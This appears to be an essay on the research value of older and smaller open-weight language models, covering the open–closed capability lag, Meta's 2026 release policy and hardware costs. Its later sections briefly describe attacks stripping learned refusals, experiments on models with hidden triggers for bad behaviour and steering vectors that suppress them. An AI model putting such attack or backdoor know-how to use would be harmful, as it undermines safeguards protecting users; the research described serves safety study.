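Some recent research still uses the 2023 models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) includes two Llama 2 models and six Pythia models alongside newer ones. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found 133 biomedical papers that used Llama 2 and 153 that used Llama 3. These totals cover several years, however, so they are weak evidence of what researchers choose now. A newer model can also share a 2023 model's name. For example, the Mistral 7B in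 *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) is version 0.3, from May 2024.

Researchers have good practical reasons to include an old model in a study, though these are weak reasons to study only old models. Including one lets them compare their results with earlier ones, which is presumably why attack studies in 2026 still included Llama 2 and Vicuna. Small models take little compute to run, and some resources exist only for particular models, such as the lists of text that each Pythia model memorised. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of security research, suggests that Llama and Mistral models were popular partly because they were easy to obtain.

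### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models are close behind closed ones on public tests. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. The average difference in score was 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

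The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Interconnects adds that such comparisons test models in a simple standard setup, without the software companies build around them for coding.

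For universities, the size of the models is now a bigger obstacle than the few months' delay in the release of weights. Two 80 GB cards could hold the largest Llama 2. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 2 bytes per weight, it needs 5,600 GB, or 70 such cards, which would cost about $1.3 million at 2024 prices. Storing the weights at 4 bits would still take 18 cards.

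### Meta's change of course

Meta, whose models much of this research used, stopped releasing the weights of its best model in 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Muse Spark, released on 8 April, was proprietary and a clean break from Llama. Mark Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, designed to carry out tasks with tools. It also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the reversal to the rising costs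 of running AI and to companies that want control over their models. Neither reason has much to do with research, so academics can't count on the policy lasting.

Glimmer suits universities in some ways. At 2 bytes per weight it takes 60 GB, so it fits on one 80 GB card, and its Apache 2.0 licence has none of Llama 2's restrictions on outputs. But Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta trained it to learn from Muse Spark. If Glimmer learned its refusals that way, attacks may overcome them quickly, as they did with Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2-Chat.

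### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Upadhyay and colleagues think so. Their proposed law would require leading companies to provide small models similar to Glimmer. Each would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the company's largest model, and the company would train it on the larger model's training data and teach it to imitate that model. The researchers estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model would cost $92,759, including 5,700 GPU-hours to train it from scratch. The smallest LLaMA took more than 14 times as many GPU-hours, so the estimate looks low, even allowing for Meta's older GPUs.

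Researchers who think these results still hold mainly point to evidence that steering vectors can be transferred between models. In a 2025 experiment, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters and a hidden trigger that set off bad behaviour. They found a vector that suppressed the behaviour, then used a small network to translate it for two larger models that also had hidden triggers. The triggers had worked almost every time in the larger models, but worked less than 5% of the time once the translated vectors were applied. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) found that safety vectors could be transferred in both directions between Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller model was safer with the larger model's vector than with its own.

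This is good evidence that related models represent some properties in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about the largest systems, because the larger models in Oozeer and colleagues' experiment had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Translating a vector generally requires activations from both models, so an outsider could not transfer one to a closed model without the company's help.

Size can also change the mechanism itself. Marks and Tegmark's study, for example, found a truth direction for number comparisons in the largest Llama 2 but not in the smallest. Small models are still the sensible place to develop a method, since a failed experiment wastes little compute, but researchers need to check the result on larger ones.

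Other questions can't be studied on a small model, even as a first step. If a model is too weak to plan a complicated attack, researchers can't use it to test whether safeguards would stop one, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that developers of closed models report approaching critical risk thresholds. Hidden reasoning is easier to study because some open reasoning models now fit on one graphics card. To study dangers that depend on high capability, outside researchers need either the hardware to run the largest open models or white-box access to closed models on the companies' own servers.
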